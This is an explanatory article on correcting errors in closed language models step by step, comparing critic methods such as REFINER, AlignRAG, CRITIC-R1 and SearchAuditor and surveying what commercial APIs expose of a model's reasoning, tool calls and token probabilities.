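# Applying step-based error correction to black-box language models

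## What is step-by-step correction, and what does a black box hide?

Step-by-step correction is a family of methods for fixing mistakes made by large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before a language model answers a hard question, it often takes intermediate steps: it writes lines of reasoning, issues search queries and processes the documents that the search returns. These methods find the first faulty step and redo the work from there.

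Many commercial systems hide their reasoning steps and return only the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning or a list of citations. A correction method that starts from the first faulty step can't be used on these systems without a substitute for the steps.

### The correction loop

Most correction methods have the same three parts. The generator is the language model whose answer needs correcting. The critic is a model or program that judges the generator's work, and refinement is the production of a new answer with the help of the critic's feedback. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, compare the three to a patient, a doctor and a treatment, and also write them as functions. The generator M takes a question x and returns an output y. The critic C takes x and y together and returns feedback f, which may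 be a single number or a paragraph of text. Refinement, R, takes all three and returns a new output y′:

y = M(x),  f = C(x, y),  y′ = R(x, y, f)

The loop can then run again with y′ in place of y.

The critic can be the same model under a different prompt, a second model, or a tool such as a calculator or a test suite, according to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026). The choice affects when the loop can stop. A test suite can end it with a definite pass, whereas a model acting as critic ends it when the output seems good enough.

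Pan and colleagues also sort methods by when the feedback arrives. It can change the model during training, steer the output during generation, or come once the output is complete. Correcting a complete output, called post-hoc correction, requires neither training nor access to the model's parameters, so it suits a model that belongs to somebody else. Step-by-step correction of such a model is harder because y, which can be any output in the general scheme, has to include the steps.

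Correction involves detecting an error, locating it, explaining it and repairing it. In *CRITIC-R1*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for search-based question answering. Its output has a field for each of these tasks. The verdict field holds "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". The location field identifies part of the generator's work, such as the third document it retrieved. The reason field explains the failure, and the fix field contains an instruction for the generator, such as to search for more evidence.

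Researchers sometimes assign these tasks to different models or study one task on its own. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024), one model checks each sentence of a response for factual errors, another writes feedback on the sentences that failed, and a third makes the edits. Because the first model judges each sentence separately, it detects and locates errors at the same time. One experiment in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) tests only repair. The researchers take the position of the mistake from an answer key, keep every step before it, and have the model regenerate the faulty step until it produces a different one or reaches a fixed number of attempts.

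The critic may miss a wrong answer, or it may raise a false alarm by judging a correct answer to be wrong. A false alarm can lead the generator to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Reasoning, retrieval and the trajectory

Two techniques supply most of the intermediate steps. In one, chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The trace can be very short. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) includes a sample chain for the question "When did the director of film Hypocrite (Film) die?", with one sentence naming the director, Miguel Morayta, and another giving the date of his death. Recent models often generate far longer traces while working on a problem.

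In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever fetches passages from an index, such as a copy of Wikipedia, and the model answers with those passages in its input. The simplest version searches once and then answers. In agentic RAG, the model chooses when to search and what to search for, and alternates between reasoning and searching until it produces an answer.

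The ordered record of all this is the trajectory. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, a repair method for agentic RAG, write it as a list

y = (ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρ_K, a)

in which each ρ is a piece of reasoning, a search query or a block of retrieved information, and a is the final answer. The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. A search query may use a name that came out of a document two steps before. An error at step k can therefore spoil everything after k and leave everything before it sound, which is why error localization means finding the earliest error and not just any error.

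Once the critic has located the error, the system can either repair the trajectory locally or rerun it. Local repair keeps the steps before the error and redoes the rest, while a rerun discards the whole trajectory and starts again from the question.

Step-by-step correction resembles the way programmers debug code. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system called LDB that splits a program into blocks and tracks the values of its variables at breakpoints, so that the model repairing the code has more information than the program's final output.

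### An example: one wrong city, two mistakes

"Where was the director of the 1958 film *The Ninth Ferry* born?" is a standard form of question, though the film is invented. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, built a large collection of such questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA, from Wikipedia articles and the Wikidata database. They call this a compositional question. It joins two facts, (film, director, person) and (person, place of birth, city), and the person linking them is the bridge entity. Ho and colleagues required the article on the film to name the bridge entity but not contain the final answer, so that this article alone would not be enough.

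*Write Back the Δ* (2026) reproduces one question from the collection with its documents. The question is where the director of *Rough Going*, a silent western from 1925, was born. One passage names the director, Wally Van. Another gives, in a single sentence, Van's birthplace (New Hyde Park, New York) and place of death (Englewood, New Jersey). The remaining passages are distractors that share words like "director" and "born" with the question but are about other people, such as a Norwegian museum director.

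In the invented case, Ilse Varga, who was born in Szeged and died in Trieste, directed the 1958 film. There is also a 1994 film called *The Ninth Ferry*, by Tomas Breen, who was born in Trieste. Here are a correct trajectory and two failed ones.

| Step | Correct | Misread document | Wrong film |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Reasoning | Find the director first | (same) | (same) |
| 2. Search | "The Ninth Ferry 1958 film director" | (same) | (same) |
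| 3. Document | *The Ninth Ferry*, 1958, director Ilse Varga | (same) | *The Ninth Ferry*, 1994, director Tomas Breen |
| 4. Reasoning | The director is Varga; find the birthplace | (same) | The director is Breen; find the birthplace |
| 5. Search | "Ilse Varga place of birth" | (same) | "Tomas Breen place of birth" |
| 6. Document | Varga, born in Szeged, died in Trieste | (same) | Breen, born in Trieste |
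| 7. Reasoning | Varga was born in Szeged | Varga was born in Trieste | Breen was born in Trieste |
| Answer | Szeged | Trieste | Trieste |

In the misread-document trajectory, the searches worked. The first error is at step 7, where the model mistakes the place of death for the place of birth. Jiao and colleagues call this a reasoning error, meaning that the model draws the wrong conclusion from sufficient evidence. Local repair can keep the first six steps and redo only step 7, with no new search.

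In the wrong-film trajectory, the first fault is step 3. The query was good and included the year, but the retriever still returned the other film. Jiao and colleagues class this as a retriever error. A more careful model might have detected the error from the date at step 4, but the bad document came first. The repair has to go back to the search, because the document at step 6 does give Trieste as Breen's birthplace and redoing step 7 would not help.

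Real retrieval systems do confuse works that share a title. In an example from *Co-LMLM* (2026), the question asked who wrote *Rage*. The expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman, but the retriever returned Bob Woodward, who wrote a different book with that title. The paper attributes the failure to the ambiguity of the question. *ReaRAG* (2025) has a similar case with "The Hard Easy", the title of both a film and a television series. The invented question is not ambiguous because it includes the year, so the retriever is at fault in the wrong-film trajectory.

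Suppose a critic sees only the question and the last row of the table. It computes C(x, a), and x and a are identical in the two failed cases, so it must give the same feedback on both (or the same distribution of feedback, if the critic is randomized). If it places the error at step 7, it is wrong about the wrong-film trajectory, and if it places the error at step 3, it is wrong about the misread document. A better critic with the same input would not help, because the input doesn't show which step failed.

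Trieste is wrong in both cases, and a critic that sees only the answer can still discover this by looking up the 1958 film. It may even supply Szeged. But with answer-only access, the critic can't reliably locate the faulty step, and so can't reliably explain what the generator did. Detection and repair remain possible, though the repair can't reuse the sound part of the trajectory.

### Two meanings of "black box"

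Terms like "black box" come from software testing and security. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as the ability to design inputs for a system, query it and analyze the outputs. They add that this access prevents evaluators from studying a system's components separately, which is how engineers usually trace a fault. The retriever and the generator are two such components in a RAG system, and one of the failed trajectories above shows a fault in the retriever while the other shows a fault in the generator.

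The definition does not specify whether written reasoning counts as output, and usage differs. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), the user of a black box sees only the output, not the process that generated it. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe black-box evaluators as seeing outputs "sometimes alongside chains-of-thought". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies access to records of an agent's tool calls and to a RAG system's document store as grey-box, the intermediate category.

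Work on correction often uses "black box" in the looser sense of closed-weight access, where the user cannot see weights or token probabilities (the numbers a model assigns to each candidate for the next word or word fragment) but may see written steps. CoBB, a correction method from 2024, is for models whose token probabilities are hidden but whose reasoning is visible. Jiao and colleagues call Doctor-RAG compatible with black-box systems, meaning that it starts after a run has finished and does not change the agent's internal loop. Its diagnosis model still reads the whole trajectory, including the queries and the retrieved documents. Much of that material would count as grey-box under the definitions in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*.

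The stricter sense is answer-only access, where the user sees the final output but no intermediate steps. A method can work on black boxes in the loose sense and be unusable in the strict one. Xiao and colleagues write in the limitations section of *CRITIC-R1* (May 2026) that their critic assumes a trajectory with visible intermediate steps, and that "applying it to black-box systems requires additional adaptation". They don't specify what that adaptation would be.

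### The ladder of access

Users can have several levels of access to a model between full access and seeing only its answer, and a correction method may need no more than one of these intermediate levels.

| Access | What the user has | What it reveals of the wrong-film trajectory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Parameters, internal activations, the ability to retrain | Every step the model wrote, and the computation behind it |
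| Token probabilities | Generated text, with scores for the likeliest next tokens | How strongly the model favored "Trieste" over other cities |
| Full trajectory | Reasoning, queries and documents as text | The 1994 film at step 3 |
| Partial record | A reasoning summary, citations, or both | Perhaps a link to an article about Tomas Breen |
| Answer only | The final output | "Trieste" |

Casper and colleagues call the access in the top row white-box access, and they count token probabilities as one of many forms of grey-box access. Providers differ in how much of the second row they offer. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), some return scores for only the highest-ranked tokens, and the number varies and may be as few as five. One reason for providers to be cautious, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that outsiders can use these scores to work out details of a model's architecture.

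Doctor-RAG and CRITIC-R1 both operate on the third row. They diagnose errors by reading text, without needing the generator's weights. The information they need can be lost between the third row and the fourth, where a summary may omit the faulty step or a citation may point to a document without showing how the model used it.

The rows are not strictly nested. A provider could return probabilities for the answer's tokens and still hide the reasoning. The third row can also split, because the party that runs the search is not always the party that runs the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* gives the example of an enterprise that deploys another company's model and holds the logs, prompts, document stores and tool-call records, but not the weights. If such an enterprise ran the search for *The Ninth Ferry*, it would have steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 even if the model's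 reasoning stayed hidden. The 1994 film would appear in the log at step 3. In the misread-document case, the log would contain a passage placing Varga's birth in Szeged, followed by the answer "Trieste", so the enterprise could infer that the mistake came after the last search.

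## What do correction methods do with the intermediate steps?

A correction method can have the critic read an intermediate step to find out what went wrong, or it can change the step, for example by replacing a bad search query, and have the generator continue from there. Both require a record of the step, but changing it also requires control over where the generator resumes.

REFINER (2023), AlignRAG (2025) and CRITIC-R1 (2026) all depend on reading the intermediate steps, but none of them resumes a trajectory partway through. The critic sends its feedback to the generator as text, and the generator writes a new response. Any user can send text to a closed model, so the obstacle for these methods is that the critic can't read the model's hidden steps.

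### Feedback on written reasoning

Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023), in *REFINER*, trained a small critic to comment on another model's reasoning. They treat a reasoning task as two predictions. The generator reads the problem x and writes an intermediate step z, then uses both to produce the answer y:

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

In a math word problem, z is an equation. The critic takes the problem and the equation as input and returns a short comment giving the type of error and sometimes its position, such as a wrong operator in the first equation. The generator then receives the problem, its previous equation and the comment, and writes the equation again. The critic evaluates only z, so it could not give feedback under answer-only access, where only y is available.

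Paying people to mark errors in reasoning is expensive, so Paul and colleagues introduced errors into correct equations instead. They changed or removed a number or an operator and recorded the change, which gave them an exact description of each error. The critic trained on these equations and descriptions had 220 million parameters, while the researchers put GPT-3.5 at 175 billion.

REFINER's trained critic helped much larger models without retraining them. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the critic's comments raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67.1% to 70.6% and ChatGPT's from 68.2% to 71.4%. Self-Refine, a method in which one model criticizes and revises its own work, barely changed their accuracy, leaving them at 67.6% and 68.2%, so the trained critic evidently contributed something that self-written feedback did not. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT wrote out their steps when prompted,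 so REFINER works on black boxes only in the looser sense that the model's weights are hidden but its steps are visible.

The generator's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the critic. In REFINER, a small generator wrote 47.2% of the equations correctly with the trained critic and 66.0% with a perfect one. But when REFINER replaced a quarter of the perfect critic's comments with random ones, the generator did worse than with the trained critic, because it had learned to rely on the feedback.

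Better steps also don't guarantee better answers. In an artificial logic task, the critic raised the share of inference rules that GPT-3.5 wrote correctly from 14.3% to 21.1%, but the share of correct conclusions rose only from 40.6% to 42.1%. GPT-3.5 reached the right conclusion far more often than it wrote the right rule. Paul and colleagues suggest that the model may not have used its written steps to reach the conclusion, or may have failed to draw the conclusion from them. In the first case, correcting the steps won't improve the answer much.

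### Checking the reasoning against documents

In RAG, a line of reasoning can look sensible and still contradict the retrieved documents. *Retrieval is Not Enough* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this reasoning misalignment and introduces AlignRAG to correct it. The paper divides reasoning over evidence into three phases, and the model can go wrong in any of them: judging which documents are relevant, connecting them to the question, and combining them into a justified answer.

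The misread document in the *Ninth Ferry* example is a clear case of misalignment, because Varga was born in Szeged according to the document but in Trieste according to the reasoning. The wrong film is harder for this kind of critic to catch, because the reasoning agrees with the documents about Tomas Breen. The critic would have to flag the error in the first phase, by judging a document about a 1994 film irrelevant to a question about a 1958 one.

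AlignRAG's critic learns from contrasts between a strong model and a weak one. The two models reason about the same question, and the differences between their responses provide material for critiques that separate reasoning that fits the evidence from reasoning that doesn't. At test time the system appends the critique to the previous response and gives both to the generator. If D is the set of retrieved documents, yₜ the response after t rounds, cₜ the critique of it, and ⊕ means joining two texts, the update is

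yₜ₊₁ = M(x, D, yₜ ⊕ cₜ)

A variant called AlignRAG-auto determines automatically when to stop, so the number of rounds doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The update changes the response but not the search. In the wrong-film case, the critic could identify that the document is about the wrong film, but another round of critique would not retrieve a document about the right one.

Wei and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter critic improved on Self-Refine by 12.1% on tasks outside its training data. It also beat an ordinary 72-billion-parameter critic by 2.2%. As with REFINER, the critic's training seems to have mattered more than its size.

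### A diagnosis in four fields

CRITIC-R1 requires more of its critic than the other two methods do. The critic reads the reasoning, the query, the retrieved passages and the answer, then fills in the four fields for verdict, location, reason and fix. The location must be the reasoning, a numbered document, or the final answer. The correct location would be the document about the 1994 film in the wrong-film example, and the reasoning in the misread-document example.

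The generator is Search-R1, a search agent trained with reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to alternate between thinking and searching. Xiao and colleagues limited it to one search per question, which returned five passages. The trajectories are therefore short, with few steps that could contain an error. The limit probably also makes Search-R1 a weaker baseline than it could be, since many questions in HotpotQA, one of the test sets, require combining facts from two articles.

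To train the critic, Xiao and colleagues needed to know where trajectories failed, not just whether their answers were wrong. They gave a stronger language model, the teacher, 5,000 HotpotQA trajectories and the reference answers. The teacher wrote several critiques of each trajectory, and the majority verdict became the reference verdict. A scoring rule then chose one critique from the majority to supply the reference location, reason and fix, so the label for where a trajectory went wrong comes from a single critique rather than a vote.

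Training has two stages. The first mainly teaches the critic when to object, using these rewards:

| Critic's answer | If the teacher's verdict is "correct" | If it is "incorrect" | If it is "unsure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Correct" | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| "Incorrect" | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| "Unsure" | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The reward matrix penalizes a false alarm by 1.0 and a missed error by only 0.3. If the critic judges that an answer is wrong with probability p, and we leave aside the cases the teacher marked "unsure", the expected reward is 0.7 − p for answering "correct", 1.5p − 1 for "incorrect" and −0.1 for "unsure". "Incorrect" has the highest expected reward only when p is above 0.68, and "unsure" never does. Even where the teacher was unsure, "correct" gets a higher reward than "unsure". The matrix therefore trains the critic to accept doubtful answers, and after training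 it did return fewer "incorrect" and "unsure" verdicts.

The second stage adds rewards for the diagnosis, behind a gate. Write v̂ for the critic's verdict and v* for the teacher's. The total reward is

r = r_format + r_verdict + 1[v̂ = v*] · (r_location + r_reason + r_fix + r_aux)

The bracket 1[v̂ = v*] equals 1 when the verdicts match and 0 when they don't, and r_aux is a penalty for empty or generic feedback. Without this gate, the critic could earn reward for convincingly explaining an error that doesn't exist. The gate also gives the critic more incentive to object than it had in the first stage, because a justified "incorrect" verdict now earns the diagnostic rewards as well.

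The location reward has one part for naming the right kind of place and another for giving the right document number. The reason and fix rewards depend on how closely the critic's words match the teacher's. No term rewards a critique for leading the generator to a right answer, so a helpful diagnosis worded differently from the teacher's would receive little reward.

### What the results count

Xiao and colleagues trained the critic only on HotpotQA and tested it on five public question sets. A language model judged whether each answer was right. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes results from their own tests of AlignRAG and Self-Refine.

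| Question set | Search-R1, uncorrected | CRITIC-R1 | AlignRAG | Self-Refine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 51.6 | 57.5 | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| HotpotQA | 48.6 | 50.6 | 43.6 | 36.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.0 | 76.3 | 41.2 | 54.2 |
| ASQA | 48.7 | 51.6 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| PopQA | 66.1 | 69.2 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| Average | 58.0 | 61.0 | 40.3 | 37.2 |

CRITIC-R1 gains 3.0 points over Search-R1 on average, ranging from 1.3 points on TriviaQA to 5.9 on Natural Questions. The 2.0-point gain on HotpotQA calls for some caution, because two runs that used the same annotated data to train the generator further differed by nearly as much, with accuracies of 49.6% and 51.4%. On Natural Questions, training the critic was clearly the better use of the data, giving 57.5% accuracy against an average of 51.7% for further generator training.

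The trained critic does more good than the untrained one because it raises fewer false alarms. Averaged over the five sets, training cut false alarms from 12.9% to 4.6%. It also cut recall, the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, from 33.1% to 17.7%.

A count for HotpotQA makes this easier to follow. Of every 1,000 questions, Search-R1 gets 486 right and 514 wrong. The untrained critic flags about 155 of the wrong answers, but also 83 of the right ones, and accuracy after refinement drops to 46.8%, a net loss of 18 answers. The trained critic flags only about 86 wrong answers and 24 right ones, and the net result is a gain of 20. (The count takes the false-alarm rate as a share of right answers, which roughly agrees with the precision that Xiao and colleagues report.)

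The most dramatic result is the drop in harmful edits on HotpotQA, from 23.1 to 1.8, but it is also the hardest to interpret because Xiao and colleagues don't define what these are percentages of. They can't be percentages of all questions. In the same table, the untrained critic has 23.1 for questions that lost a right answer and 2.6 for those that gained one. If those were percentages of all questions, accuracy would have fallen by about 20 points, but it fell by 1.8. If they were percentages of the right and wrong answers respectively, accuracy would still have fallen by about 10 points. On Natural Questions, harmful edits barely changed, from 4.3 to 4.0.

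In another table, the trained critic's feedback corrects 38.9% of the wrong HotpotQA answers, although the critic flagged only 16.7% of them. Perhaps "unsure" verdicts also trigger a refinement, or the tables cover different subsets of the questions. The accuracy and detection figures are consistent with each other, which makes them safer evidence than the correction rate.

The results suggest that the critic's diagnosis contributes to the gain beyond its bare verdict. After the first stage of training, accuracy was 48.8% on HotpotQA and 53.3% on Natural Questions, only 0.2 and 1.7 points higher than with no critic. The second stage added another 1.8 and 4.2 points, but it also changed how often the critic stepped in, so the diagnosis may not account for all of that increase.

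The refinement prompt instructs the generator to solve the question afresh, treat the critique as a hint, and ignore it if the evidence doesn't support it. Some corrections may therefore come from the second attempt rather than from the critique. Xiao and colleagues don't report a control in which the generator retries the flagged questions without a critique.

### Why AlignRAG did badly in these tests

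In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, AlignRAG is less accurate than uncorrected Search-R1 on all five question sets, by 5 points on HotpotQA and by almost 34 on TriviaQA. These results are weak evidence that AlignRAG makes answers worse.

The two papers compare AlignRAG with different baselines. Wei and colleagues claim an improvement over Self-Refine, and AlignRAG still beats it in the newer tests, on three of the five datasets and by about 3 points on average. The newer tests also used a critic with 3 billion parameters, while the original critic had 8 billion.

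The generator may have changed as well. Xiao and colleagues describe it in one place as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1's training, but elsewhere say that all generation-based methods use plain Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If AlignRAG ran on the plain model, Search-R1 is not its uncorrected baseline, and the gap between them partly reflects the effect of Search-R1's training.

AlignRAG's scores on TriviaQA also look odd. Its answers score 71.1 for word overlap with the reference answers but only 42.7 for similarity of meaning, measured with sentence embeddings, while Search-R1 scores 74.9 and 84.8. An answer identical to its reference gets full marks on both measures, so high overlap should usually come with high similarity. Self-Refine shows the same mismatch on TriviaQA. A difference in how the researchers extracted or scored these answers could explain part of AlignRAG's deficit, but only a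 rerun with the original 8-billion-parameter critic and a known generator would settle it.

### From reading to intervening

Some systems intervene in the intermediate steps. *Critic-R* (2026), which is unrelated to CRITIC-R1, describes a critic that inspects Search-R1's individual retrieval calls during the run and repairs the bad ones. Others, such as Doctor-RAG, wait until the run has failed and then resume it from the faulty step.

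*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the faulty step is enough for a good repair. The researchers took 213 failed runs by Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, on questions about recent events. An auditor based on GPT-5.5 read each trajectory and picked the step where the search went wrong. The researchers kept everything up to that step, added an instruction, and let the agent continue. The agent recovered in 17.4% of cases with the auditor's specific instruction, compared with 5.6% with a generic request to reconsider inserted at the same step.

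Starting over from the question fixed 9.4%, more than resuming from the chosen step without a useful instruction. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the resumed agent inheriting the reasoning that led it astray, which it keeps following when the guidance is poor. In CRITIC-R1's terms, the location field is of little use without a good fix.

Finding the step is also difficult, even when the whole trajectory is visible. Liang and colleagues had experts annotate 1,243 failed searches, which averaged 73 messages each, compared with the single search in CRITIC-R1. Although the auditor knew that every run had failed, it found the exact step in only 44.9% of cases and came within the experts' margin of tolerance in 58.7%. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports similar figures for a wider range of tasks. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, located the critical step in 40% to 44% of cases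 on average, with credit for guesses up to three steps early. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, none exceeded 26%.

Those models are no longer the strongest available, but newer work still gives the critic the full text. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra reads a failed solution and marks each error that the original model didn't later correct. It has to quote the passage containing the error, and a program sends the response back if the quotation doesn't match the solution. It must also flag any error that follows from an earlier one, which, like quoting, requires access to the written steps.

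When the steps are hidden, a correction method therefore loses a diagnosis that would often have been wrong anyway, at least for long searches. Liang and colleagues collected trajectories only from open-weight models with visible reasoning and left hidden reasoning to future work.

### What is left of a critique without the steps

Suppose CRITIC-R1 had to judge the wrong-film trajectory from only the question, the answer "Trieste", and the information that this answer was wrong. The lack of intermediate steps would affect some of its four fields more than others.

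| Field | With the whole trajectory | With the answer only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Location | The document about the 1994 film | The answer |
| Reason | The retriever returned another film with the same title | Varga was not born in Trieste |
| Fix | Search again and check the year of the film | Check where Varga was born |

The location field is affected most. Only one of its three kinds of entry is left, so it always holds the same value and carries no information. The reason can only state why the answer is false, and the fix can't specify whether the generator needs to run a new search or reread documents it already has.

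Without the intermediate steps, a critic can still give a verdict, but only on the answer. Xiao and colleagues describe the verdict in one place as a judgment of the trajectory and in another as a judgment of the answer. The difference matters because flawed steps sometimes lead to right answers. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to grade the individual steps of search trajectories. Among trajectories chosen as training examples only because the final answer was right, 19.8% contained at least one flawed intermediate step. Choosing with a process reward model, which scores each step, reduced this to 10.7%. An answer-only critic with perfect judgment would pass every flawed trajectory that reached the right answer. That does no harm to a user who wants only the answer, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reasoning.

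Training the critic is less of an obstacle than running it. REFINER's critic improved GPT-3.5 even though it was trained on corrupted equations rather than GPT-3.5's own output. A developer could likewise train a critic on an open model's trajectories and apply it to a closed model, as long as the closed model's steps are visible when the critic runs. In the table below, the last column shows what is needed to build the critic, and the other columns show what is needed to use it.

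| Method | Read the reasoning | Read the documents | Resume from a chosen step | Change a search | Train on step labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REFINER | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, made by damaging correct steps |
| AlignRAG | Yes | Yes | No | No | No, it trains on critiques of whole responses |
| CRITIC-R1 | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the fix calls for a new search | Yes, written by a teacher model |
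| SearchAuditor | Yes | Yes | Yes, to apply its repairs | Yes, through the instruction it adds | No, it prompts existing models |

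## What do closed models reveal besides the answer?

Developers use closed models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive responses. In late 2026, the main APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw reasoning trace, but developers can usually get a reasoning summary and a record of some tool calls along with the answer. This is the partial record on the ladder of access.

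The table compares the developer guides of OpenAI and Google with Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for Claude models.

| What the developer receives | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 22, 2026) | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (November 25, 2026) | Google, models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 6, 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw reasoning | No | No | No |
| Reasoning summary | On request | On request | On request |
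| Encrypted reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of reasoning | Separate token count | Included in the billed output | Separate token count |
| Calls to the developer's own tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The API sends the developer an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning because the model often has to continue that reasoning in a later request, for example after a search. The developer returns the copy with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model. The developer may therefore store the record that a critic needs without being able to read it.

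Token counts show only how much the model reasoned. OpenAI says the count usually ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, even when the developer sees none of it.

*RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of answer-only access from October 2026. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned only an answer through an OpenAI-compatible chat interface, with no summary or encrypted reasoning. The endpoint billed 9,949 completion tokens. That count includes the answer, so it is an upper limit on the length of the hidden reasoning.

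RECAST, which reconstructs a plausible line of reasoning from the answer, treats it as normal for a modern closed model to return only the answer. But Anthropic's API returns encrypted reasoning for Sonnet 5.5, and a summary on request. In 2025, Anthropic was already warning developers that OpenAI's software kit would not return Claude's detailed thinking. RECAST's default configuration also sends requests through a relay, which may have removed more of the reasoning. A developer who receives only answers from Claude may therefore be able to get a partial record of its reasoning by switching interfaces.

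Consumer apps are separate products, so the settings in the table don't describe what those apps show. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* (December 1, 2026), Claude.ai and the coding tool Claude Code manage the encrypted reasoning for the user.

### What a summary preserves

Reasoning summaries vary in how much a critic can check. In one of Anthropic's examples, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary lists all three divisions that lead to the answer, 21, so a critic could check each one. In OpenAI's example, the task is to name the capital of France. Apart from a remark that the answer is well known, the summary is mostly about how brief and charming the reply should be, so a critic has almost nothing to check.

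Google recommends reading the summary of a model's reasoning when the model gives an unexpected response, and using it to steer the model toward the right result. This is a manual version of step-by-step correction, and it works only if the summary includes the faulty step. For the question about *The Ninth Ferry*, a summary like "I identified the director and looked up the birthplace" would fit the correct trajectory and both failed ones.

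According to Anthropic, a different model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning, so a critic that finds a mistake in a summary can't determine whether it came from Claude or the summarizer.

Some Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, also write progress updates between tool calls. In Anthropic's example, the model reports that a program never refreshes an expired login token and announces that it will edit the file responsible. A critic could compare such an update with the result of the previous tool call. But the model may skip updates, and it writes fewer of them at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls, where they would probably be most useful to a critic.

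Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). On Anthropic's newest models, the summary is off by default. OpenAI may require organizations to verify themselves before they can use summaries with its latest reasoning models.

### Tool calls and searches

Tool calls are easier to see than reasoning because the developer's software often has to carry them out. The model returns a request, such as a search query, and pauses. The software runs the search and sends back the documents it finds, so the developer has a record of both the query and the documents.

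If the provider runs the search, the developer sees only what the provider returns. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an interface, still in beta in May 2026, that lists the events of a run in order, with separate entries for Google Search calls, their results, and the model's thoughts. Each thought contains an encrypted signature and sometimes a summary. The list is close to a trajectory with the reasoning hidden, although a search result isn't necessarily the full text that the model read. Claude's responses also mark calls to tools that run on Anthropic's servers.

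### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Token probabilities could show a critic where the generator was unsure, but reasoning models offer little access to them. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got probabilities from GPT-5.1 by turning reasoning off. This workaround probably fails on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which rejects that setting. Claude ignores requests for token probabilities made through OpenAI's SDK, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* (September 2026).

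A developer can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. Claude returns one answer per request, so ten answers take ten requests, and the developer pays for the hidden reasoning in each. Newer Claude models also reject changes to the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, so the developer can't use it to make the answers more varied.

### Resuming from a chosen step

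Local repair requires the generator to continue from a point the developer chooses. Open-weight models can continue from any word. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 print their reasoning between two markers, then give the answer. A developer who runs either model can insert text after the opening marker, and the model continues as if it had written that text itself.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recover from a faulty first reasoning step. It paired each of 53 competition mathematics problems with such a step and inserted the step into the reasoning of eight open-weight models. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points for most of the models, but the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was unaffected.

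Liao and colleagues couldn't insert a faulty step directly into the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The APIs accepted the step only as part of the user's message, so the researchers added an instruction to treat it as the model's own reasoning and continue from there. The results differed from those for the open models, which the researchers attribute to the format. A model may treat reasoning in the user's message as a distraction or as part of the question. The results therefore can't show how well the closed models recover from their own mistakes.

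Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but developers could not insert a step into it. A critic could have read the reasoning and located an error, but a developer couldn't have corrected the faulty step and let the model continue from there.

Even the imitation may no longer work. Its prompt asked each model for its full thinking process, and Anthropic now warns that several models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may refuse requests for their internal reasoning. Since version 4.6, Claude models have also rejected prefilling, where the developer writes the start of the answer and the model completes it.

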